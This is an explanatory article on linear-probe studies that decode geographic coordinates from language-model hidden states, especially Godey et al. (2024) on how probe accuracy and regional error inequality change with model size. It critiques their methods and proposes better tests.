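# Linear probes for geographic coordinates in language models of all sizes (Godey et al. 2024)

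## How Gurnee and Tegmark read a world map from Llama-2

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested how well a simple statistical model can predict the latitude and longitude of places from the internal states of language models. They recovered a rough map of the world even from very small models, and a better one from larger models. Accuracy still varied between regions, and by their measure it varied more in the larger models.

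Godey et al. took their method and list of places from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). Gurnee and Tegmark had fitted the same kind of statistical model to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and plotted its predictions as a recognisable map, with the continents roughly in place.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barenholtz (2026) reran part of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment in *World Properties without World Models* and found that 97% of the place names span more than one token in Pythia, a set of openly released research models. The median was three tokens.

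The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers using information from other tokens. The list for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, also called an activation or an internal representation. A hidden state has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama-2-7B has about 7 billion parameters and Pythia-160M has about 160 million.

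The numbers in a language model's hidden state are unlabeled, so researchers use a linear probe to test whether some weighted sum of them gives the latitude. A linear probe is a linear model that learns to predict a property from the hidden states of a frozen language model, meaning one whose parameters stay fixed while the probe learns.

### Fitting the probe

For latitude and longitude the procedure has four steps.

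1. Run each place name through the language model, alone or after a short prompt.
2. At a chosen layer, save the hidden state of the name's last token.
3. Fit a ridge regression on 80% of the places, with their true coordinates as the targets.
4. Predict the coordinates of the other 20% and compare them with the truth.

Gurnee and Tegmark use the last token of a place name because its hidden state is the first that can reflect the whole name. Llama-2 processes text from left to right, so a token's hidden state can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "Caspian Sea", the state for "Caspian" cannot reflect "Sea".

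Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Gurnee and Tegmark write it as

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

Here *n* is the number of training places and *d* is the length of a hidden state. *A* is a table with *n* rows and *d* columns, one hidden state per row, and *Y* is a table with *n* rows and two columns, the true latitudes and longitudes. *W* holds the probe's weights in *d* rows and two columns. The double bars with the small 2s mean the sum of the squares of all entries in a table, so the first term is the total squared error of the predictions *AW*, and the second is the penalty, weighted by λ (lambda). "Arg min" means the *W* that makes the whole expression smallest, which is called Ŵ. The right-hand side gives Ŵ directly, without a search. There, *I* is the identity matrix (ones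 on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), ⊤ swaps rows and columns, and the exponent −1 marks a matrix inverse.

The probe estimates a new city's latitude by multiplying each number in the city's hidden state by the matching latitude weight and adding up the products. It estimates longitude the same way, using the longitude weights.

The penalty is needed because the probe has so many weights, 4,096 per coordinate for Llama-2-7B, and only roughly 31,700 training places to fit. Without it, the regression could fit chance patterns in the training places and then predict new places badly. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ without using the test places. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each candidate value by how well the probe predicts each training place when fitted to all the others.

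### What an R² of 0.9 means

The main score is R², the share of the variance in the true coordinates that the predictions account for on test places:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the true value for place *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ the prediction, and *ȳ* the mean of the true values. Suppose five test places lie at latitudes 60, 40, 20, 0 and −20, and the probe predicts 50, 40, 10, 10 and −10. Four predictions are off by 10 degrees and one is exact, so the squared errors add up to 400. The mean latitude is 20, and the squared distances from it (1,600, 400, 0, 400 and 1,600) add up to 4,000. R² is therefore 1 − 400/4,000, or 0.90. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than guessing the mean scores below 0.

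Ten degrees of latitude is about 1,100 km, so an R² of 0.90 can go with large errors. In Barenholtz's rerun on a subset of the test places, Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude, but the median error was 758 km. An error of that size can place a city in the right part of a continent but often in the wrong country.

Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a 500 km error matters far more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia, so they also report a "proximity error". For each place, this is the fraction of all places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is. Zero is best, and random guessing gives 0.5.

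Longitude runs in a loop, so places at 179° east and 179° west are only two degrees apart, but a regression on the plain number treats them as 358 degrees apart. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) finds signs that a model's internal vectors may follow the loop. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the plain number, which puts places near the 180° line at a disadvantage.

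### Earlier maps from text

The idea that ordinary text contains a map is older than large language models. Newspapers tend to mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts, and Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used this to arrange 50 large US cities on a plane, placing cities close together if their names appeared in similar contexts. The resulting positions correlated with the true ones at 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the newspaper. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth from word co-occurrence in *The Lord of the Rings*. Other researchers used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that occur near it. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, predicted dozens of kinds of facts about countries from Word2Vec,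 a widely used set of such vectors. Of the numeric facts, latitude and longitude were predicted best. For cities, the distances between predicted positions correlated with the true distances at 0.88. Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, used the method most similar to the later probes, a linear regression with a ridge penalty from word vectors to points on a sphere, which avoids the jump in longitude at 180°. On 316 test cities, the mean error ranged from 1,437 km to 3,776 km depending on the embedding, compared with about 10,000 km for random placement.

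Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, extended the question to neural language models. They put the names of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and extracted hidden states from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three models from the late 2010s. Their linear probe had an average error of 3,780 km for the smaller BERT and 3,077 km for the larger one, 4,148 km and 3,686 km for the smaller and larger RoBERTa, and 4,498 km for GPT-2, the worst of the models. When they randomly shuffled the coordinates among the cities as a control, errors rose to about 7,000 km. The models therefore contained some geographic information, and the larger versions contained more, but Liétard and colleagues called the amount "limited". Word2Vec did about as well as the neural models. Its error was 3,447 km with the linear probe,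 second only to the larger BERT, and 2,612 km with a small neural network as the probe, the best result of all.

Gurnee and Tegmark thought this literature was too limited. They said the earlier studies of word vectors covered a few hundred well-known cities and found weak correlations, and that the largest model Liétard and colleagues tried had 345 million parameters. Their criticism of the word-vector studies is only partly fair, since Gupta and colleagues used 1,645 cities and found a correlation of 0.88, but their point about model size is fair, since Llama-2-70B is about 200 times larger than that 345-million-parameter model. However, Gurnee and Tegmark did not test Word2Vec or any other static embedding on their own places, so they did not show whether the neural models outperformed static embeddings.

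### The World dataset

To build a longer list of places, Gurnee and Tegmark queried DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, for populated places, natural places and structures such as buildings. They matched each entry to its English Wikipedia article and dropped any with fewer than 5,000 page views between 2018 and 2020, using page views as a rough sign of whether a language model would have information about the place. This left 39,585 names with coordinates, including Los Angeles, St. Peter's Basilica, the Caspian Sea and the Canary Islands. Godey and colleagues reused the list but report 39,504 names.

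About a quarter of the entries ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The probe would then have read the hidden state for "Iowa" instead of the one for "Dallas County", because it reads the last token. Gurnee and Tegmark reworded such entries, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the state's name comes earlier in the string, where the model can still use it.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that their list of places is skewed. It comes only from English Wikipedia, so it leans towards the English-speaking world. The kinds of place also vary by country. For example, the list has many more railway stations for the United Kingdom than for any other country. These skews matter more for comparing regions than for a single overall score, because they affect how many training places each region has and how obscure its test places are.

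Gurnee and Tegmark made two more lists on a finer scale, one of 29,997 places in the United States and one of 19,838 in New York City.

### The scores

Gurnee and Tegmark presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They trained probes at every layer of three Llama-2 models. The table gives R² on test places for the linear probe and a nonlinear one, both 60% of the way through the layers.

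| Model | World, linear | World, nonlinear | US, linear | US, nonlinear | New York, linear | New York, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.219 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

The World scores are high at every size, so they have little room to rise. From 7 to 70 billion parameters, the score rises from 0.881 to 0.911, which cuts the unexplained share of the variance by about a quarter. Barenholtz repeated the Llama-2-7B measurement and got a similar score of 0.87.

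Gurnee and Tegmark expected low scores for New York City, since most of the entries are obscure schools, churches and housing projects. They took the largest model's improvement as a suggestion that big enough models could form detailed maps of single cities. Garg (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *How High Is 0.6?*, which predicts the same coordinates without a language model, by counting fragments of two to four characters in each name. For New York, this gave an R² of 0.33 (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). Llama-2-70B's score falls inside that interval, and the two smaller models' scores fall below it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which may be all the probe needs. On the World dataset, spelling alone reached 0.61, a surprisingly large part of the way to 0.88 but still well short of it.

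The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 units, could have picked up curved or conditional patterns that a weighted sum misses. It raised R² by at most 0.02 on World places and lowered it in New York. Gurnee and Tegmark call this strong evidence that the models represent location linearly, "or at the very least" that it is linearly decodable. The weaker claim is safer because a linear probe with thousands of weights can still do much of the computation itself. However, the number of weights does not seem to explain the score. When Barenholtz compressed the Llama-2-7B hidden states to 300 numbers, R² fell by only 0.01 or 0.02.

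R² rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark began at the first layer, while Barenholtz probed the last token's vector before any layer had processed it. In Llama-2-7B, a probe on that vector reached an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at layer 24 of 32. This fits earlier work on how language models recall facts, which found that the early and middle layers gather information about a subject at the last token of its name.

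Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little or no difference to the scores, and neither did a hint that the place was in the United States or New York. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them to a lesser degree. Godey and colleagues put every name into the question "Where is X in the world?". Since asking for coordinates had little effect, a sensible question like this should not change the result much either, at least in Llama-2.

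The probes also worked on kinds of places they had not been trained on. When Gurnee and Tegmark left one kind, such as natural places, out of the probe's training data, the average proximity error for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.120 to 0.151, still well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Probes also predicted dates well. On Llama-2-70B, they reached an R² of 0.835 for the death years of historical figures and 0.885 for the release dates of songs, films and books.

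Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model". Besides the probes' scores, they relied on tests with countries left out of the probes' training data and on single neurons whose activity tracks location. They acknowledged that a probe's success does not show that the language model uses the coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the same probes on six smaller models from the Pythia family, and accuracy again rose with size. These models ranged from 160 million parameters, the smallest size they tried, to 6.9 billion. All six trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the larger models' higher accuracy did not come from more text. Llama-2 scored far higher than Pythia, probably because it trained on 2 trillion tokens, as Gurnee and Tegmark suspected. They dropped Pythia from the rest of their analysis for that reason.

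## How accuracy changes with model size

Godey et al. (2024) tested how much geographic information a probe can recover from language models of different sizes. Their smallest model has 14 million parameters, 500 times fewer than the 7 billion in the smallest Llama-2 model.

### Godey and colleagues' experiment

Godey and colleagues put each of the 39,504 place names into the question "Where is X in the world?" and took the hidden state of the name's last token. They fitted and scored a ridge probe as Gurnee and Tegmark did. For each model they used the layer with the best score, which was generally the last one.

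Godey et al. (2024) tested six suites of decoders (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo, mGPT and Llama-2) and the encoders BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa-v3 and XLM-R. Decoders learn by predicting the next token and read text from left to right, so their hidden state for the place name can reflect "Where is" in the prompt but not "in the world?", which comes later. Encoders read the whole text at once, so their hidden state for the name can reflect both.

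R² rose with model size across the suites, for both decoders and encoders. The paper gives exact scores for four Pythia models. The table lists these scores, along with the share of variance each probe left unexplained (1 − R²) and the length of each model's hidden state.

| Model | R² | Unexplained share | Numbers in a hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.343 | 0.657 | 128 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.553 | 0.447 | 768 |
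| Pythia-1B | 0.679 | 0.321 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.750 | 0.250 | 2,560 |

Barenholtz's later measurement for Pythia-2.8B agrees closely. Barenholtz gave the model each name without a question, probed a different layer, and got 0.74.

The map from Pythia-14M is very rough, although Godey and colleagues conclude that even tiny models produce "visually meaningful world maps". Its R² of 0.343 means that the typical error (the root mean square) is about 81% as large as it would be if the probe always guessed the mean, compared with 50% for Pythia-2.8B. The two smallest models in the table also score below the 0.61 that Garg got from the spelling of the names alone, so their scores by themselves can't show that they learned where places are. The lower scores don't prove that the models contain nothing beyond spelling, because Garg's method could use thousands of letter combinations, while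 the probe on Pythia-14M could use only 128 numbers.

### Models that do better or worse than their size suggests

BERT did unexpectedly well, with the 336-million-parameter BERT-Large matching Pythia-1B, which is three times larger. One possible reason, which Godey and colleagues don't test, is that most of BERT's training text came from English Wikipedia, which is also the source of the places in the World dataset.

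XLM-R and mGPT, which were trained on text in many languages, did worse than expected. XLM-R scored below the other encoders, and mGPT scored slightly below Pythia models of the same size. Godey and colleagues found the XLM-R result interesting because text in more languages should cover more of the world. But the test uses English names, and a multilingual model has to divide its capacity among many languages.

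Comparing models by total parameter count may also make XLM-R look worse, because the total includes its large vocabulary table. The base version stores 768 numbers for each of about 250,000 tokens. That uses about 192 million of its roughly 278 million parameters and leaves about 86 million for processing text. An English-only model with the same total has a smaller vocabulary, so it has more parameters for processing text.

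### What "scaling law" means here

In language-model research, a scaling law is usually a fitted equation that predicts a model's loss (its error at predicting text) from the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the computing power. Many are power laws, in which each doubling of size cuts the loss, or its reducible part, by the same percentage.

Godey and colleagues use the term "scaling law" loosely. They plot R² against size for each suite but report no equation, exponent or margin of error in the text. Apart from the four Pythia scores, they give the values only as points on a plot. The paper is good evidence that larger models in a suite tend to score higher, but it doesn't give a formula for predicting the score of an untested model.

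The four Pythia scores are too few to derive such a formula. Between neighbouring models in the table, R² rises by 0.060, then 0.048, then 0.047 per doubling of size. The unexplained share of the variance falls by about 10%, 12% and 15% per doubling. Neither rate is constant, and extrapolating them leads to different predictions. A Pythia model with 110 billion parameters would reach a perfect R² of 1.00 if the last rise per doubling continued, but about 0.90 if the last percentage cut continued, as in a power law.

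The shape of the trend also depends on which parameters we count. About 13 million of Pythia-14M's 14 million parameters are in two tables with an entry for every token in its vocabulary, one for reading tokens and one for predicting them. From Pythia-14M to Pythia-160M, the total number of parameters grows 11-fold, but the number outside these tables grows about 70-fold. If we count only the parameters outside the tables, the rise in R² per doubling seems to increase with size, from 0.034 to 0.039 to 0.043, whereas it seems to decrease if we count all parameters.

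### Separating size from training data

Larger models often train on more text, so a difference in accuracy between unrelated models can come from data rather than size. Comparing Pythia models avoids this problem because they all trained on the same text in the same order.

A comparison of Pythia with Llama-2 is much harder to interpret, because Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text (2 trillion tokens against 300 billion). Gurnee and Tegmark's largest Pythia model is almost the same size as the smallest Llama-2 model, so size can't explain why Llama-2 scored far higher. A single curve through both suites would make gains that probably came from the extra text look like an effect of size.

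Even within Pythia, larger models generally have more layers and longer hidden states, and they use more computing power during training. The small models were also trained on far more text relative to their size, about 21,000 tokens per parameter for Pythia-14M and 107 for Pythia-2.8B. Comparing these models can therefore show how accuracy changes when a larger model trains on the same text, but not whether the extra layers, the longer hidden states or something else produced the improvement.

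### How the study relates to Gurnee and Tegmark's

Godey and colleagues describe their work as extending Gurnee and Tegmark's to smaller models, and in their introduction they mention only the results for Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But Gurnee and Tegmark also probed six Pythia models, so the two studies overlap. Godey and colleagues probably left out the Pythia results because the first version of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper, from 2023, used only Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark added the Pythia results in a revision.

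Two groups found the same trend in Pythia, which makes the result on size more credible. Godey and colleagues' new contribution is to add decoders below 160 million parameters, several other decoder suites and all of the encoders.

The studies differ on which layer is best. Godey and colleagues found that the last layer was generally best. Gurnee and Tegmark found that R² stopped rising about halfway through the layers of Llama-2. Barenholtz compared ten points, from the input to the last layer, on places held out of the probe's training data and selected layer 24 of 32 for both Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B.

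These findings may conflict less than they seem to. If scores are almost level across the second half of a model, small differences could make the last layer score highest in one study and an earlier layer score highest in another. Small models may also behave differently from Llama-2. Pythia-14M has only six layers, so it may still be adding information about a name in its last layer. The choice of layer probably has little effect on the overall trend, since the gap between Pythia-14M and Pythia-2.8B is so large.

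### Whether longer hidden states explain the gain

Larger models usually have longer hidden states, so their probes have more weights. A probe on Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 weights per coordinate, and one on Pythia-14M has 128. The larger model's probe could therefore score higher even if the model contained no more geographic information, because it can fit a more complicated pattern to the roughly 31,600 training places.

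Godey and colleagues tested whether larger models score better only because their hidden states are longer. They joined each hidden state to a copy of itself, which doubled its length without adding information. Scores got slightly worse for every model they tested, so they concluded that length alone doesn't explain the difference.

The test is weaker than it looks, because a ridge probe on a doubled hidden state is the same as a ridge probe on the original with half the penalty. To see why, let *A* be the table of hidden states and *Y* the true coordinates, as before. The doubled table is *A* next to a second *A*. The probe now has two sets of weights, *U* for the first copy and *V* for the second, and it minimises

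$$\|Y - A(U+V)\|_2^2 + \lambda\left(\|U\|_2^2 + \|V\|_2^2\right)$$

The predictions depend only on the sum of the two sets, *S* = *U* + *V*. The penalty depends on how the probe divides that sum between the copies:

$$\|U\|_2^2 + \|V\|_2^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|U+V\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|U-V\|_2^2$$

The last term is zero when *U* and *V* are equal, so the cheapest choice is always an even split. For example, a single weight of 6 costs 36, but two weights of 3 cost only 9 + 9 = 18 and give the same prediction. With an even split, the problem becomes

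$$\min_S\; \|Y - AS\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|S\|_2^2$$

Joining the hidden state to a copy of itself has the same effect on ridge regression as replacing λ with λ/2. This only weakens the penalty and gives the probe no new patterns to use.

This could also explain the slightly worse scores. If Godey and colleagues kept λ fixed, the doubled probe had too weak a penalty and may have fitted more chance patterns in the training places. If they had tuned λ freely for each probe, the doubled version could have used twice the penalty and matched the original exactly. Either way, the result doesn't show what would happen with 2,560 different numbers instead of 128.

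A better test gives the probe the same number of inputs for each model. Barenholtz did this by fitting new probes to the first 300 principal components of each model's hidden states. These components are weighted sums of the hidden-state values, ordered by how much of the variation in those values each one captures.

| Model | Full hidden state, latitude / longitude | 300 components, latitude / longitude |
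|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.87 |

Llama-2-7B scored 0.12 higher than Pythia-2.8B for latitude and 0.09 higher for longitude, both with the full hidden states and with 300 components. Its advantage therefore doesn't come from giving the probe more inputs.

Barenholtz designed this check to compare language models with static word embeddings, which have 300 numbers per word, so it only partly answers the question about size. The two models differ in training data as well as size, and neither is small. Pythia-14M's hidden states can't be reduced to 300 components because they have only 128 numbers. A full test would reduce the hidden states of every Pythia model to 128 components or fewer and check whether the larger models still scored higher.

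Gurnee and Tegmark had also tried smaller sets of components within Llama-2. They found that a few were not enough, partly because the first several mainly separated different kinds of places. As they added components, the predicted north-south and west-east order of places became accurate before the coordinates did. A test with too few components could therefore miss geographic information that the model has.

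### Newer and larger models

In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) tested the effect of model size at a much finer geographic scale. They fitted ridge probes on 100 of the 1,000 most populous towns in mainland France and measured the error in kilometres on the other 900. They used models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and always probed the last layer.

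At 16 bits per parameter, the models' release format, the probes tended to become more precise as model size increased from 500 million to 32 billion parameters. This suggests that size also helps with locations within a country. The trend is less certain than the one on the World dataset because each probe had only 100 towns to learn from.

Decoupes and Guille could run the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models only at 4 bits per parameter, since the full versions didn't fit on their single graphics processor. Storing parameters with fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory but makes each parameter less exact, and it lowered the probes' precision in every case. The compressed 70- and 72-billion-parameter models did about as well as, or worse than, uncompressed models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Because of the compression, these results don't show that the benefit of size ends at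 32 billion parameters. Decoupes and Guille recommend using the largest model that fits in memory without compression.

The prompt mattered more than Gurnee and Tegmark had found. Probes did consistently better when the town's name came in a question than when it stood alone. A request for the coordinates generally worked best, especially in French, though there were exceptions such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Two differences between the studies might explain why the prompt mattered more. Including "the city of" in the question makes clear that Nancy is a town, not a person, which may matter more for French towns than for the World dataset. The last layer is also close to the model's prediction of the next word, so it may depend more on the question in the prompt. Godey and colleagues used one question for every model, which keeps their comparison consistent, but another question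 might have helped some models more than others.

Training a base model to follow instructions can also change the probe results. In the Llama family, Decoupes and Guille got better results from the base models than from the instruction-tuned ones, but they found no significant difference for Qwen or for most Mistral models. A comparison of sizes should therefore use models at the same stage of training.

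In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) probed 17 newer models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters and found that accuracy did not clearly rise with size. R² was between 0.43 and 0.68 for every model, and near zero when the coordinates were shuffled. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.53 and 0.43. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.60 and 0.61, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.56 and 0.67.

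This is weak evidence against an effect of size, because Wu and colleagues used only 45 cities. In each round, they trained the probe on 36 cities and tested it on the other nine. Llama-2-7B scored 0.88 with a probe trained on about 31,700 places, so the much lower scores for newer and larger models in Wu and colleagues' study probably reflect the small training set. With only nine test cities per round, one or two bad predictions can also change a score considerably. They also ran the models with 24 billion parameters or more at 4 or 8 bits, which may have lowered those models' scores. Their study supports the claim that a rough map can be decoded from many recent models, but it is too small to show how the quality of the map changes with model size.

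*GPSBench* (2026) gives some evidence about still larger models. It tested how well models link coordinates to places by scoring their written answers instead of probing their hidden states. Among Qwen3 models, country-level accuracy rose from 59.4% at 8 billion parameters to 63.4% at 14 billion, 73.2% at 30 billion and 86.5% at 235 billion. Province-level accuracy rose from 26.4% to 52.5%, but none of the four models exceeded 2.8% at the city level. The two largest models use only about 3 billion and 22 billion of their parameters for each token, so their total size overstates the computation behind each answer. Written answers also depend on whether a model can retrieve and express the information it encodes, so these percentages can't extend Godey and colleagues' R² curve.

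## Whether larger models are more geographically biased

Larger models locate places more accurately on average, but some regions may gain very little. To check, Godey and colleagues measured the probe's error on the Pythia models separately for each continent and country. They concluded that larger models are "more geographically biased", but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the error remaining in larger models is more unevenly distributed.

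### Error by region

Godey and colleagues measured the mean squared error in each region, which is the squared difference in degrees between predicted and true coordinates, averaged over the region's test places. This error fell on every continent as the Pythia models grew, but the gaps between continents did not clearly close. They judged the gaps from a plot and report no statistical test.

In the predicted maps, larger models seemed to improve most in the Southern Hemisphere, so Godey and colleagues measured the regional errors to check this. Pythia-1B's errors were large in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and smallest at the latitudes of North America and Europe.

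### What the Gini coefficient measures

Godey and colleagues summarised the unevenness with the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. They applied it to the average squared error of each country or continent. It is 0 if every region has the same error and approaches 1 if a single region out of many has all of it. The usual formula is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} |x_i - x_j|}{2N\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i}$$

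Here *x*ᵢ is the error of region *i* and *N* is the number of regions. The numerator adds up the differences in error between all pairs of regions. It counts each pair twice, once in each order, and the 2 in the denominator corrects for this.

The formula in the paper lacks the 2. If the sum includes every ordered pair, the result is twice the usual value and can approach 2, although the paper gives 1 as the maximum. The formula is correct if the sum counts each pair only once. The trend is the same either way, because doubling every coefficient doesn't change the order of the models.

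The Gini coefficient rose with model size for both countries and continents. But it can rise even when every region improves and the gap between regions shrinks. For example, if a small model has squared errors of 400 in region A and 600 in region B, and a larger model has 100 and 200, the gap halves but the Gini coefficient rises.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in region A | 400 | 100 |
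| Error in region B | 600 | 200 |
| Absolute gap | 200 | 100 |
| Gini coefficient | 400 / (2 × 2 × 1,000) = 0.10 | 200 / (2 × 2 × 300) = 0.17 |

The larger model reduces the error in both regions and halves the gap between them. The Gini coefficient still rises because the error falls by 75% in region A but only 67% in region B. If both errors had fallen by the same percentage, the coefficient would have stayed at 0.10.

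The direction of the trend can also depend on whether we measure errors or correct answers. Suppose a small model gets 40% of questions about region A and 60% of those about region B wrong, and a larger one gets 10% and 20% wrong. The Gini coefficient of the error rates again rises from 0.10 to 0.17. But the rates of correct answers go from 60% and 40% to 90% and 80%, so their Gini coefficient falls from 0.10 to 0.03. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which tests how well models simulate the values of people in 59 countries, applies the coefficient to accuracy, so its results aren't directly comparable with Godey and colleagues'. It also reports the absolute gap between the best and worst countries, which makes it easier to distinguish these meanings of inequality.

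Larger Pythia models are therefore "more biased" in a relative sense. They are no less accurate for any continent, and Godey and colleagues don't show that the absolute gaps grew. Their conclusion that larger models tend to be more biased "according to the Gini coefficient" is more careful than the unqualified claim in their introduction.

Chance may also affect the coefficient for countries. Barenholtz's test places, which come from the same list, average only about 25 per country, and because the list is so uneven, many countries must have far fewer. One very bad prediction can dominate the average for such a country. Recalculating the coefficient on random resamples of the test places would show how much of the rise could be due to chance.

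### The search for a cause

Godey and colleagues attribute the regional gaps to the models' training data. To test this, they searched for country names in 3.5 million samples from The Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They found 15 million matches, covering 98% of the countries in the World dataset. They correlated the number of matches for each place's country with the squared error for that place.

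Godey and colleagues counted country names instead of town names because some town names are also ordinary words. A search for Fully, a town in Switzerland, also finds the English word "fully", which would make the town seem far more prominent than it is. Software can often tell such meanings apart, but they wanted to avoid the computation needed to run it on so much text and the biases it might add. The drawback is that every place in a country gets the same count, so a hamlet in the United States is treated as being as prominent as New York.

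Places in frequently mentioned countries tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was mild and, for the smallest model, not statistically significant. Population had no clear link with error. Places further south had larger errors, but this link weakened slowly as models grew.

Errors become less closely linked to latitude as models grow, even though the Gini coefficient rises. This complicates the claim that bias grows with size. Both trends can be true if more of the inequality in larger models is between countries at similar latitudes.

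Godey and colleagues also found that countries with more people appear more often in The Pile, with a correlation of 0.52. Since a place's population didn't predict the probe's error in locating it, they concluded that only a minority of people benefit from the models' better geographic knowledge. This doesn't follow, because a village can lie in a populous, well-mapped region. To find out how many people benefit, one would need to add up the populations of the regions the probe locates accurately.

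The link with country mentions is also only a correlation. Countries mentioned often in English text probably also have more entries in the World dataset, since it comes from English Wikipedia. The probe would then train on more places in those countries, which could reduce its errors there regardless of what the language model had learned. Comparing Pythia models with each other can't settle this, because they all trained on the same text. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on texts that differ in how often they mention each country.

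### How the probe could create regional gaps

The probe's training data and the way Godey and colleagues scored the probe could produce some of the regional differences. The problems below cast doubt on whether the language models are the only cause, but they are not demonstrated errors in the results.

The probe's training data includes far more places in some regions than in others. Among the places Barenholtz could match to a common set of static word embeddings, 2,406 were in Africa, 3,526 in Oceania, 7,104 in Asia, 9,614 in Europe and 9,953 in the Americas. Ridge regression minimises the total error over all training places, so reducing the average error in Europe counts about four times as much as the same reduction in Africa. The probe may therefore fit Africa poorly even if the language model encodes African locations well. But the number of places can't be the only reason for the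 gaps, since Oceania has more places than Africa and still stood out for its large errors.

A ridge probe also pulls its predictions toward the mean of its training places, so its errors are larger for places far from that mean. Suppose the mean latitude is 30° north and the probe moves every prediction 20% of the way toward it. Oslo, at 60° north, is then off by 6 degrees, a squared error of 36. Sydney, at 34° south, is off by 12.8 degrees, a squared error of 164, more than four times Oslo's. This could help explain the larger errors in the south. It can't by itself explain why the Gini coefficient rises with model size, because a weaker pull would shrink all of these errors by the same percentage, which leaves the coefficient unchanged.

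The jump in longitude at the 180° meridian mainly affects Oceania. If the language model represents Fiji, at about 178°, and Samoa, at about −172°, as neighbours, the probe may predict a longitude between those two numbers for both, on the wrong side of the world. The scoring also exaggerates errors that cross the meridian. A prediction of −175° for Fiji would be 7 degrees off but would count as 353 degrees off. Its squared error would equal the combined squared error of more than 1,200 places each 10 degrees off.

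This problem could also contribute to the rise in the Gini coefficient. A better language model wouldn't remove the jump, so some errors in Oceania could stay large while errors elsewhere fall. When Barenholtz left all of Oceania out of the probe's training data, the median longitude error there was 181 degrees for Pythia-2.8B. Two places can't be more than 180 degrees of longitude apart, so at least half of those errors were overstated. The effect is probably smaller in Godey and colleagues' experiment, because their probe's training data included places in Oceania.

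Degrees also misstate east-west distances away from the equator, because one degree of longitude shrinks from about 111 km at the equator to about 56 km at 60° north. Squared error in degrees therefore exaggerates east-west errors in northern Europe compared with those in central Africa. If Godey and colleagues had measured error in kilometres, Europe's advantage over Africa might have been larger.

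Giving each continent the same total weight in the probe's training would test whether the uneven list contributes to the gaps. If the gaps shrank, the list would be part of the cause. If they stayed the same, that would strengthen the case that the language models themselves encode some regions less accurately.

Measuring error in kilometres along the Earth's surface would correct the scoring. The probe would also have to predict points on a sphere, as Konkol and colleagues' did, so that the jump in longitude didn't distort its training. If the Gini coefficient then stopped rising with model size, the longitude problem would be a likely reason for the original trend. Decoupes and Guille already score probes in kilometres, but they tested only French towns, so their results can't show differences between continents.

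### Regional gaps found without a coordinate probe

Earlier work found regional bias in the text that models write. *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models* (Faisal and Anastasopoulos 2023) identified the units in GPT-2, mGPT and BLOOM that respond most strongly to news about each country. Neighbouring countries often shared such units, so the models had some information about which countries are close together. But when GPT-2 and BLOOM generated text, they mentioned the most prominent countries even more often than real news did. About 11.5% of the people, places and other entities in the generated text came from the United States. A model could have this bias in how often it mentions countries and still locate every country correctly.

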